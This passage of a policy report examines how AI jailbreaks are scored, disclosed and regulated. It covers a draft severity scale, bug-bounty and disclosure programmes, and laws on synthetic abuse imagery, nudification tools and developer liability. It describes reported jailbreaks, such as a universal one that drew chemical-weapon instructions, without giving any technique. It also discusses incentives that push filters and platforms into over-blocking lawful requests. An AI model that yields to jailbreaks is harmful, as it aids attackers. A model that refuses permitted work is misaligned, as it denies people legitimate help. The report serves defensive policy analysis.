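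Adding the scores may seem odd, because the factors behind them multiply. The expected damage depends roughly on what each attack gains from the model, times how many kinds of target it works on, times how many people can carry it out. But if each extra point stands for a several-fold increase, adding points is the same as multiplying the underlying quantities:

log(gain × breadth × users) = log(gain) + log(breadth) + log(users)

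This works unless one of the quantities is zero. If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing they didn't already have, the product is zero however many people can use it, but a simple sum could still be high. Anthropic's draft avoids this by ending the scoring when capability gain is zero and rating the jailbreak CJS-0, regardless of the other axes. Breadth needs no such rule because a breadth score of zero means the technique still works on one vulnerability, which can be enough.

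Graders may raise the initial level if they think the scores understate the danger, but they may not lower it. Anthropic's grounds for raising it include that the jailbreak exploits something basic about the model that will take a long time to fix, that it could become much worse when combined with another unfixed jailbreak, or that a single output is bad enough by itself to justify a higher level.

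### One flaw at two dates

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 in a very widely used logging component. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find the flaw when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak would have received a serious rating.

Now suppose someone jailbreaks a model today and gets the same answer. Attackers and defenders have better tools now, and every security scanner already detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero. Scoring stops there, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

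Graders also need to be able to raise a jailbreak's rating. A technique that had found only the Log4Shell vulnerability would have scored zero for breadth, even though the flaw put a vast number of systems at risk. One of Anthropic's grounds for a higher rating is the discovery of a new, critical and hard-to-find vulnerability in widely used software, which describes Log4Shell in December 2021 almost exactly.

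It makes sense to compare a jailbreak with current tools, because an ability that is advanced today may later become ordinary defensive practice, as the Frontier Model Forum points out in its work on cyber risk. In the Fable 5 episode, the government took a model away from everyone over a jailbreak technique that Amazon had reported. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, the technique gave no capability gain and would rate CJS-0, which the scale classes as informational.

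### Where the scale can mislead

The result for Fable 5 should also make readers a little suspicious, because Anthropic wrote the scale after the suspension and had a strong interest in Amazon's finding scoring low. The scale is still right to measure uplift, and the government would have benefited from measuring it. But several features of the draft could make a jailbreak look less serious than it is.

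A jailbreak's score can depend on when it is assessed. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones at computer attacks, so a jailbreak that gives attackers abilities they can't get elsewhere in June might score zero by December. A developer that took six months to grade it could then truthfully report that it was harmless. Graders should compare the jailbreak with the tools available on the day the report arrived, and record both that date and the date of the assessment.

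A jailbreak's score for capability gain depends on what graders compare it with. Suppose the same technique works on two companies' equally capable models. If each company may count the other's jailbroken model as a tool attackers already have, both can score the gain as zero, and neither has an urgent reason to fix anything. Graders can avoid this by comparing the jailbreak only with what attackers could do if every affected model were repaired.

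Adding the scores can also start very different techniques at the same level. A technique that gives experts a severe new ability, but works on one vulnerability, takes great skill to use and remains secret, might score 4 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 4. Another that gives slight help, works on a few tasks, takes a fair amount of effort and is fairly hard to find might score 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4. Graders could raise the first rating but not lower the second, so a cautious team may end up with many ratings that are too high.

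Discoverability is the axis most likely to give researchers the wrong incentive. Keeping a jailbreak secret lowers its score, and posting it online raises the score to the maximum. This accurately measures immediate danger, but if the developer fixes the highest-rated jailbreaks first, a frustrated researcher can get faster action by publishing. Secrecy is also hard to judge because the developer can't know whether a criminal has independently found the same technique.

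The draft's breadth score counts targets and types of attack, not the number of companies whose models are vulnerable. *Jailbreak Evaluation* presents an earlier scoring system whose first dimension is "Model Impact Radius". A technique that works on every leading model is worse than one that works on a single model, if only because a user whose account gets banned can use it on another company's model.

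The scale would also be hard to apply to other subjects. A tester can check a computer exploit by running it on a spare machine, and can see the same day whether a weaker model's version also works. Nobody can safely test instructions for a pathogen this way, so judging capability gain in biology would depend on expert opinion. For CSAM, the comparison with existing tools makes no sense, because the harm to a child in a picture is no smaller if another image generator could have produced it.

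### The industry's version

Security specialists have long argued about such ratings. They use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rate the severity of ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* draws lessons from two decades of CVSS and from two newer systems, EPSS and SSVC. EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw soon, and SSVC helps an organisation decide how to respond. Specialists developed both because severity alone was a poor guide to which flaws to fix first.

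Anthropic's draft combines severity and likelihood in one number. That suits a minister who needs to know whether to worry, but a developer with 30 open reports would learn more from the separate scores. CVSS ratings come with the individual judgements behind them, so a reader who disagrees with one can change it and recalculate. Anyone who publishes a CJS level could easily include the judgements behind it too.

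Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that in November the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own CVSS-style rating system. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of the four axes in Anthropic's draft.

The proposal's source may matter more than any change to the criteria. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, and its *Publications* page records that Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Anthropic did not name OpenAI or Meta as partners when it announced its draft. If all six companies used the same scale, a government could at least compare their ratings.

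### Who should do the scoring?

Developers mostly grade the severity of jailbreaks in their own models. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that this hides how large the risk is. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Gleave heads FAR.AI, which estimated the price of a universal jailbreak for leading models. They report that companies use different criteria, often unpublished, so one company may treat a jailbreak as an emergency while another barely notices it. Developers also like to announce that their models withstood outside testing, which gives them a reason to play down any jailbreak the testers find.

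The rule against lowering a CJS level does little about this, because most of the judgement goes into the four scores, particularly capability gain. A grader who wants a low result can set those scores low without breaking the rule.

Publishing the criteria would help, and Anthropic has done so for computer attacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome the CJS scale and want other developers to join the work and extend it to other catastrophic risks. They also propose letting researchers appeal to an independent expert. A company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include such cases in its published statistics.

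A small test could show how much a jailbreak's severity rating depends on who assigns it. Several companies and an outside panel could rate the same 20 jailbreaks, all already fixed, without seeing each other's ratings. If each company rated jailbreaks of its own models a level lower than everyone else did, governments would have good reason to stop relying on self-assessment.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government run a single process for receiving reports of new jailbreaks, assessing their severity and matching the response to it. It also recommends that CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) meet model providers every month to monitor whether attackers or defenders are gaining ground. A process like this might have prevented the confusion in June, because officials would have had an assessment to consult before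 they acted.

A government grader has no product to protect, but it has other interests. The NSA also breaks into foreign computer systems, so researchers might reasonably hesitate to send it working jailbreaks. Companies and governments outside the United States would have little say in the ratings, although the June controls affected their users most directly.

The leading developers prefer to handle this among themselves. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a safety standards body by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Competitors may judge each other's failures more strictly than their own, but they also share an interest in mild ratings, because a critical rating for one could bring new restrictions on all.

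Barton-Cooper and Gleave favour an independent clearinghouse modelled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has received reports of software flaws since 1988. The clearinghouse would accept reports all year, grade them by a common standard, and notify every affected developer and the relevant authorities at the same time. It would also publish how common and severe jailbreaks are and how long each developer takes to fix them. Participating developers would fund the rewards for people who report jailbreaks.

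This seems the best of the four options because it separates the grader from both the company that sells the model and the government that might restrict it. Its weakness is that no developer has to take part. In July 2026, researchers at several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the CERT centre's existing process. It is at an early stage and also depends on companies choosing to respond.

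### Reporting a jailbreak today

A researcher who finds a serious jailbreak now may have no way to report it to the developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to do so. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) either exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws or have no such programme.

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for building a chemical weapon. The only response was an automated reply. Google directs people to the feedback buttons in its products, which give them no way to explain a technique and no confirmation that anyone has received the report. Google argues that a disclosure programme is the wrong tool because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines.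 That is partly true of the underlying weakness, but a developer can't train a filter to catch a new technique without hearing about it.

Fear of lawsuits may also discourage companies from replying. If a company acknowledges a report and someone later uses the jailbreak to cause harm, the acknowledgment could help victims prove negligence. This gives companies a perverse incentive to leave reports unopened, though nobody has shown that it explains any particular failure to reply.

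Researchers who test for jailbreaks take legal risks, because trying to obtain harmful output usually breaks a developer's terms of service. In ordinary security research, many companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take action against people who test in good faith and follow the rules. That promise may not cover jailbreaks if the company's programme excludes them. An honest researcher can therefore lose an account or face legal action for the same kind of testing that the company's own red team does.

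Bounty programmes solve part of the problem by authorising the testing and paying for results. OpenAI and Anthropic both run them for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply, and those accepted must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids them to reveal jailbreaks without the company's consent, even ones it has already fixed. OpenAI's covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

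Some secrecy is necessary, because publishing a working jailbreak for weapons advice is dangerous. But these agreements have no end date, and they don't make clear whether a researcher may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. The researcher may then have to choose between leaving other models vulnerable and breaking a contract. Moussouris has questioned why anyone would sign such an agreement, especially when they may not get paid.

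Anthropic's newer programme, which covers jailbreaks of Fable 5 for computer attacks, is much more open. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish the finding after coordinating the date with Anthropic, but the programme pays nothing. Anthropic itself has warned that some people may sell jailbreaks to criminals if there are no legitimate, well-paid channels. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that the two programmes differ more because of the pressure on the company in June than because of how dangerous each subject is.

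### Deadlines

Even well-connected researchers have little influence over what happens after they report a jailbreak. FAR.AI tests models for many leading developers before release. In Gleave's experience, the developers listen but dispute how serious the findings are, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act. Gleave and Barton-Cooper have a stake in this, since a stronger disclosure system would give outside testers more work and more power. Their complaint is still easy to believe, because no rule gives testers any say in how developers respond.

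Software companies faced the same conflict decades ago and settled on coordinated disclosure. The researcher tells the company privately, then publishes a few months later, whether or not the company has fixed the flaw. The deadline gives the company time to fix the flaw and a reason to do it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar limit for jailbreaks. After a fix or a reasonable period, researchers could describe their findings in general terms but would keep the full prompts and harmful answers secret.

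That exception matters because a software update usually closes a flaw completely, while a new filter may stop one version of a jailbreak and miss a close variant. Publishing the details could therefore help attackers even after the fix. A general description gives the public most of what it needs: which model was vulnerable, in what subject, how severely and for how long.

Developers can also share details with each other privately. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced a voluntary agreement for signatories to exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that the agreement covers advanced computer attacks as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the agreement. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether a jailbreak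 that one company has fixed still works on its competitors' models a month later.

Anthropic has promised to notify the relevant government agencies quickly about significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards so that the agencies can test them. It also says it will give government evaluators earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. If evaluators have tested a model's filters before release, they should need much less time to judge a report like Amazon's.

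A waiting period before disclosure makes least sense for an open-weight model, because no fix will reach the copies already in use. Secrecy also protects very little when users can remove the model's refusals without a jailbreak.

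## What does the law forbid, and whom does it hold responsible?

Few laws mention jailbreaking. Legislators have mostly banned particular outputs and divided responsibility among the user, the company behind the tool, the site that hosts the output and the developer of the underlying model. Duties are generally lighter for those less directly involved with the output. A user can go to prison for one image, while in most places a model's developer only has to publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents.

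### People who make, keep or share images

In England and Wales, it is a crime to make, possess or share child sexual abuse material, whether it was made with a camera, editing software or a generative model, as the Youth Justice Legal Centre explains in *AI-generated child sexual abuse material (AI-CSAM)*. A 2009 law extends the ban to images that don't look like photographs, such as cartoons.

The law on intimate images of adults depends on consent. The Online Safety Act 2023 made it a crime to share an intimate image, or threaten to, without consent or a reasonable belief in it. That includes deepfakes, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *The legal response to AI-generated sexual deepfakes*. Making an intimate deepfake without sharing it remained legal until 6 February 2026, when it became an offence to create one without consent or ask someone else to (Digital Policy Alert, *Intimate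 image-related offences in Data (Use and Access) Act enter into force*).

In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is real or AI-generated. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the person shown is an adult and three if the person is a child. The Act doesn't punish someone who makes a deepfake of an adult and never publishes it, though some state laws may.

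### How much synthetic material can American law ban?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects some wholly synthetic material. In *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), prosecutors allege that a software engineer used the image generator Stable Diffusion on his own laptop to make hundreds of sexual images of children, and sent some to a minor on Instagram. They accept that the images don't depict real children. On 25 August, the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of one charge, possessing the images at home. He still faces charges of producing the images, distributing them and sending them to a minor.

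The judges had to apply three Supreme Court decisions. In 1969, the Court ruled that a state can't punish someone merely for possessing obscene material at home. (Roughly, material is obscene if it appeals to sexual interest in a patently offensive way and has no serious value.) In 1990, the Court allowed states to ban private possession of CSAM showing real children, because buyers sustain a market that harms those children. In 2002, it refused to treat computer-generated images the same way, because producing them abuses nobody.

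| Material | Possession at home | Distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Shows a real child | Crime | Crime |
| Wholly synthetic and obscene | Protected, according to the Seventh Circuit | Crime |
| Wholly synthetic but not obscene | Protected | Protected |

The government argued that offenders could use synthetic images to groom children, that the images might encourage abuse, and that banning them would shrink the market for images of real children. It also argued that convincing fakes make it hard to prove that an image shows a real child. The Supreme Court had rejected all four arguments in 2002, and the appeals court considered itself bound by that decision.

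The argument about proof is much stronger now than it was in 2002. Few people could have made a convincing fake then, but a defendant caught with photographs of real abuse can now plausibly claim that AI made them. Two of the three judges wrote separately that guidance from the Supreme Court would help. But the government mostly repeated its old arguments instead of offering new evidence, and the research the judges looked up themselves was inconclusive on whether such images lead to abuse.

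The ruling may protect fewer people than it seems to. Someone who generates images at home has also produced them, and the production charge against Anderegg still stands. The case also did not involve altered photographs of real children, which the Supreme Court suggested in 2002 were closer to ordinary CSAM.

Other courts can also reach different results, since the Seventh Circuit covers only Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, the Eighth Circuit rejected a similar argument from a man convicted of receiving obscene anime images of children, because the First Amendment doesn't protect obscenity even when the children are fictional. The two decisions are compatible, since receiving material involves more than having it at home, but the distinction is small because most people who possess an image they didn't make must have received it from someone.

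### Tools built for abuse

Generating CSAM was already illegal in Britain, but possessing a model that someone had retrained to produce it was not, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026). The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* criminalises making, adapting, possessing or supplying a "CSA image-generator", with a maximum sentence of five years. A person who possesses or supplies one has a defence if they prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. In August, the official text still marked this offence as not in force.

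A second offence, on "nudification" tools, took effect on 29 June 2026. Under the Act, a person who makes or supplies a tool for generating fake intimate images can get up to three years in prison. A court must decide whether a reasonable person would think the tool was made or supplied for that use. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026), written by two ministers, explains that the ban targets the people who design and supply such tools rather than their users. The ban also covers tools for making consensual images.

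The supplier has a defence if it can prove that it took "all reasonable steps" to stop people using the tool without the consent of the person pictured. This comes close to requiring safeguards that work, although a reasonable step can still fail. The standard is demanding because a photograph doesn't show whether the person consented, so a supplier would probably have to check at least that the user is the person pictured. Company directors who consent to the offence or connive in it are also guilty.

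The European Union has amended its AI Act to ban selling, operating or using an AI system that generates realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The Official Journal of the European Union published the change in July as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), and the ban took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). A parallel ban covers systems that generate CSAM. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). The AI Act doesn't apply to people who use AI for purely personal reasons, so national criminal law still governs what they do.

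The British offence depends on a tool's purpose, while the European ban is worded around what a system generates. A British prosecutor would struggle to prove that an ordinary design program is a nudification tool merely by showing that someone jailbroke it. Under the European wording, a provider's liability depends largely on how far its safeguards count in its favour. If one successful jailbreak were enough to break the law, hardly any capable image generator could be sold legally, so regulators will have to consider how easily and how often a system's safeguards fail.

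### Taking images down

Removal duties apply to whoever hosts an image, regardless of how it was made. Since 19 May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required platforms in the United States to remove a non-consensual intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. These duties mainly cover sites where users publish content and exclude email. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, enforces them.

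Britain's Online Safety Act requires social networks and search engines to assess the risk of illegal content, take steps to reduce it, and remove any they find. In April 2026, Parliament approved a 48-hour limit for removing reported intimate images, though many of the Act's provisions take effect only when ministers set a date. According to Osborne Clarke, disobeying a formal Ofcom decision about such images will be a crime. Ofcom also announced stricter rules on CSAM in November, in *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026).

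Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a company that hosts users' content is generally not liable for it until it learns that something is illegal. It must then act quickly, though the Act sets no fixed deadline. It must also give people a way to report content, and must explain its removals to the users affected. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess how their services could spread illegal content and reduce the risk, or face fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. The Act forbids governments from making platforms monitor everything their users post.

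Both approaches help a victim only after someone has published the image. A 48-hour deadline is much better than weeks of unanswered emails, but a picture can reach everyone at a school in an afternoon.

### Which chatbots do these laws cover?

Legislators wrote these laws with posts in mind, but chatbot answers often aren't posted anywhere. Ofcom explains in *AI chatbots and online regulation* that it treats an AI-generated image that a user shares on a social network like any other content. But the Online Safety Act may not cover a private chat with a chatbot, which is why Ofcom couldn't investigate the separate Grok app.

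The Act doesn't cover a chatbot if users can't interact with each other through it, it doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and it doesn't generate pornography. The providers of two chatbots that pose the same danger can therefore have different duties because only one of the chatbots searches the web.

The government now has the power to close the gap with regulations. On 8 December, it opened a seven-week consultation on how to use that power, described in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). The proposals cover image, video and audio generators as well as AI agents. Providers would have to assess and reduce the risk of their service producing illegal content, or face fines of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ministers expect to put regulations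 before Parliament in 2027.

The Digital Services Act fits chatbots almost as badly, because its rules for hosts cover information that users provide, and a chatbot's answer comes at least partly from the provider's own system. A chatbot that searches the web may count as a search engine under the Act. In the United States, the 48-hour rule is unlikely to help with a picture that exists only in a private chat, since nobody has published it.

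### Duties on model developers

Laws for the developers of the most capable models mainly address catastrophes and have little to do with fraud or fake nudes. Most do not specify how resistant a safeguard must be to manipulation.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main duties | Must the safeguards work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Commission can enforce since 2 August 2026 | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | To some extent: developers must reduce the risk, but there is no required score |
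| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days | No, but developers must do what they promised |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar, with reports within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | No, but an outsider checks the developer's work |
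| US executive order | Signed on 2 June 2026 | Voluntary cooperation before release | No |

The EU AI Act sets two levels of duty for developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. All developers must document how they built the model and summarise its training data, with some exemptions for open models. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Their developers must run adversarial tests, including attempted jailbreaks, and reduce the serious risks they find. They can show compliance by following a code of practice that independent experts wrote in 2025.

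Since August, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order a developer to fix a problem, and restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The law firm Orrick notes in *EU AI Act Update* (2026) that the July amendments also expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the Commission's specialist unit. The power to test matters most for jailbreaks, because a developer can have a good written safety plan and still have a filter that is easy to bypass.

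California's SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation for failing to follow its own framework. This encourages developers to keep their promises, but it also gives them a reason to promise little. By comparison, the EU's fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover could reach €600 million for a company with turnover of €20 billion.

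The duty to report incidents also leaves out some jailbreaks, because California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires actual harm, such as deaths after someone steals a model or harm from a catastrophic risk. If a researcher finds a universal jailbreak for weapons advice but harms nobody, the discovery probably doesn't qualify. State officials may therefore not learn of the weakness until someone exploits it.

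New York's RAISE Act takes much the same approach. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would also have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have been a real test of safeguards. The governor negotiated a version closer to California's, without that ban. Illinois's SB 315 adds an independent auditor, which the other two lack. But an audit is only as strict as the standard the auditor applies, so a company with a weak plan can pass by following it faithfully.

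The federal government has relied on cooperation with developers. In June, President Trump signed an order titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" (Pompilio, 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*). The order told agencies to design, by 1 August, a voluntary framework for developers to work with the government before releasing a model (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*). It also made prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers a priority for the Attorney General, but this added no new crime because unauthorised access was already illegal.

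The executive order creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, as quoted in Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. Ten days after Trump signed it, the government used export controls to take Claude Fable 5 off the market. A developer may reasonably conclude that officials will stop treating cooperation as voluntary if they become worried.

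State laws may change. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports that in early June, members of Congress from both parties circulated a draft bill that would temporarily override some of them. A single national rule would be simpler for developers, but if it replaced the states' reporting requirements with voluntary reporting, developers could choose not to report.

### China tests the output

China regulates the output of public chatbots much more directly. Under rules in force since August 2023, the provider of a generative AI service is responsible for its output as a publisher is. The rules ban CSAM and fraud, as well as content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or harms the national image. A provider that finds illegal output must stop it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report the matter. It must also act against users who break the law.

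Services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment before launch. A 2024 technical document set numerical tests for this assessment. One requires a model to refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it should refuse, and another requires it to refuse no more than 5 per cent of a set it should answer. These figures come from the provider's own questions, so they are weak evidence of how the model would handle a determined attacker. Still, none of the Western laws described above sets a numerical limit for either kind of error.

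Since September 2025, Chinese providers have also had to label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's hidden data, and platforms have had to check uploads for those labels. The EU imposes a similar but narrower duty. From 2 December, even generators that were on the EU market before August 2026 must mark their output in a form that software can read.

China's system shows that a government can require tests of a model's output, not just a published plan. The danger is that a filter that blocks bomb-making instructions can block criticism of the government just as reliably, and providers do better on China's tests by blocking both. A democracy could copy the method without China's list of banned subjects, but it would need courts that can stop officials from adding subjects to its own list.

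### Who answers for one fake photograph?

Suppose a man in Leeds uploads a colleague's holiday photograph to an undressing app and posts the result on a social network. A British company runs the app on rented cloud servers. The app uses a foreign developer's open-weight image model, whose licence forbids sexual images of real people.

| Who | Possible liability in Britain | Best defence |
|---|---|---|
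| User | Creating and sharing an intimate image without consent | A reasonable belief that she consented |
| App company | Supplying a nudification tool | Proof that it took all reasonable steps to prevent misuse |
| Cloud company | Supplying the same tool, if it knew what it was storing | It didn't know, and removed the tool promptly once it did |
| Social network | Failing in its duties on illegal content | It had proper systems and removed the picture quickly |
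| Model developer | Probably none | A reasonable person wouldn't consider a general model a nudification tool |

The user has almost no defence. The app company's defence is nearly as weak, because a business whose main feature is digitally undressing people will struggle to prove that it tried to prevent this. The developer's licence helps the developer a little but does not help the app company.

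Until the colleague complains, the cloud company can say that it merely stored a customer's files. After the complaint, it must remove the tool or risk prosecution. The exemption is written for storage, so it is less clear how it would apply to a company that also runs the model for its customer.

The developer is the hardest to hold responsible, although its model produced the image. The EU's duties on systemic risk would probably not apply, since training an image generator usually takes far fewer calculations than the threshold of 10²⁵. The developer would be easier to hold responsible if it had retrained the model on nude pictures and advertised it for undressing people, because it would then be making the tool itself.

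When a chatbot's developer also runs the app and the social network, as with Grok, the same group has to answer for the model, the tool and the post, and can't shift the blame to another company. If the photograph showed a child, the user would also be guilty of possessing the resulting image.

In the United States, the Take It Down Act would apply to the man once he posted the picture, and to the network if it ignored a removal request. It wouldn't apply to the app. The colleague would have to rely on state law or sue.

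### Should developers pay for what users do?

Criminal law mostly doesn't hold developers responsible, so the main dispute is about civil damages. Supporters of liability argue that developers can prevent harm more cheaply than anyone else, because one improvement to a filter protects everybody, while victims can't protect themselves and often can't find the user who harmed them. They also argue that damages would reward safeguards that work, since a court considers the injury and not just the quality of a published plan.

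The usual standard is negligence. A common way to express it, which the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, is that a company should take a precaution if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent:

B < (p₀ − p₁) × L

B is the cost of the precaution, L the loss if the harm occurs, and p₀ and p₁ the chances of harm without the precaution and with it. Suppose a filter costs $10 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $5 billion attack from 1 to 0.5 per cent. It prevents an expected loss of $25 million a year, so leaving it out would be negligent. But if the filter's false positives also cost honest users $20 million a year, the total cost is $30 million and leaving it out would not be negligent. Courts seldom have figures like these, and the people whose harmless requests a filter blocks are not usually parties to the case.

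American courts have begun to consider whether the idea applies to chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and declined to rule at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the decision.

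*Raine v. OpenAI* is more relevant to jailbreaks. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI, arguing that ChatGPT's design contributed to their son's suicide. OpenAI replied that he had broken its terms, including the ban on bypassing safeguards, and that ChatGPT had repeatedly directed him to seek help. In American product law, misuse is a much stronger defence when the maker couldn't have foreseen it. An AI developer will find it hard to argue that jailbreaks in general are unforeseeable, because it pays red teams to look for them.

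Both cases concern harm to the user. A person hurt by someone else's jailbreak has a harder claim, because the attacker's crime comes between the model and the injury. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a claim that social media companies had aided a terrorist attack merely by offering the attackers' organisation the same service as everyone else. The developer of a general chatbot can likewise argue that it only offered the attacker the same service as other users. That argument is weaker if a researcher had already reported the same jailbreak to the developer and the developer did nothing.

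American websites also rely on Section 230, a 1996 law that protects them from most claims over content that someone else provided. A chatbot's answer is harder to describe as someone else's content. The two lawmakers who wrote Section 230 have said that it doesn't cover generative AI.

Europe is moving further towards liability. A directive that applies to products sold after 9 December 2026 treats software as a product, so a person injured by a defective program doesn't have to prove negligence. The maker also can't escape liability just because a third party's act contributed to the damage, which could matter a good deal when a criminal exploits a weak safeguard. But the injured person must show that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect. One successful jailbreak shouldn't be enough to show that, because no safeguard stops every attack. The directive also exempts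 free and open-source software supplied outside a business.

Opponents of developer liability worry most about open-weight models, because developers can't control what happens to them after release. If developers had to pay for every crime committed with an altered copy, only very rich companies could afford to release one. This was a major objection to SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm. The governor vetoed it in 2024. SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans, followed a year later.

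A fair compromise is to hold a developer liable when it left out a precaution that comparable companies already used, or ignored a specific warning. A developer would then be liable if its hosted service complied with plain requests for sexual images of real people, but not if a new attack got past its well-tested filter. For open weights, the test would apply to what the developer did before release, while it still controlled them.

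### The pressure to block too much

Broad duties can also push companies into blocking lawful material. A platform risks a fine if it leaves up an illegal image, but usually loses only a little traffic if it removes a lawful one. If the first mistake costs $50,000 on average and the second $20, then by the same reasoning as Anthropic's safety margin, the platform should remove anything with more than a 0.04 per cent chance of being illegal (20 ÷ 50,020), including pictures that are 99.9 per cent likely to be lawful.

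Something like this may be happening in Britain. IBTimes UK reports in *Sex Workers Blast UK Government's 'Diabolical' New Porn Ban* (2026) that platforms removed large amounts of adult content and tightened their reviews around the new pornography offences in the Crime and Policing Act. Performers fear that the law could criminalise consensual material, and worry about their livelihoods. Some of the removed content may have been illegal, so the amount alone doesn't prove that platforms overreacted. But a platform has little reason to check which videos are lawful if nobody penalises it for removing lawful ones.

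The Take It Down Act makes the problem worse because it protects platforms that remove lawful images in good faith and does not require them to offer the poster an appeal. Someone could use a false report to take down a news photograph or a rival's legitimate work. The Digital Services Act is better designed here, because it entitles users to reasons for a removal and, on all but the smallest platforms, to a free complaints process for challenging it.

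The risk varies with the subject. For CSAM, almost any amount of extra blocking is acceptable, since so little lawful material resembles it. For intimate images of adults, a platform can remove a reported picture within 48 hours and restore it later if the report was false, which harms the person who posted it much less than delay harms a victim. Mistakes caused by duties on chatbots are harder to correct, because a user who gets a refusal has no post to restore and may never learn whether the law required the refusal or the company was just being careful.
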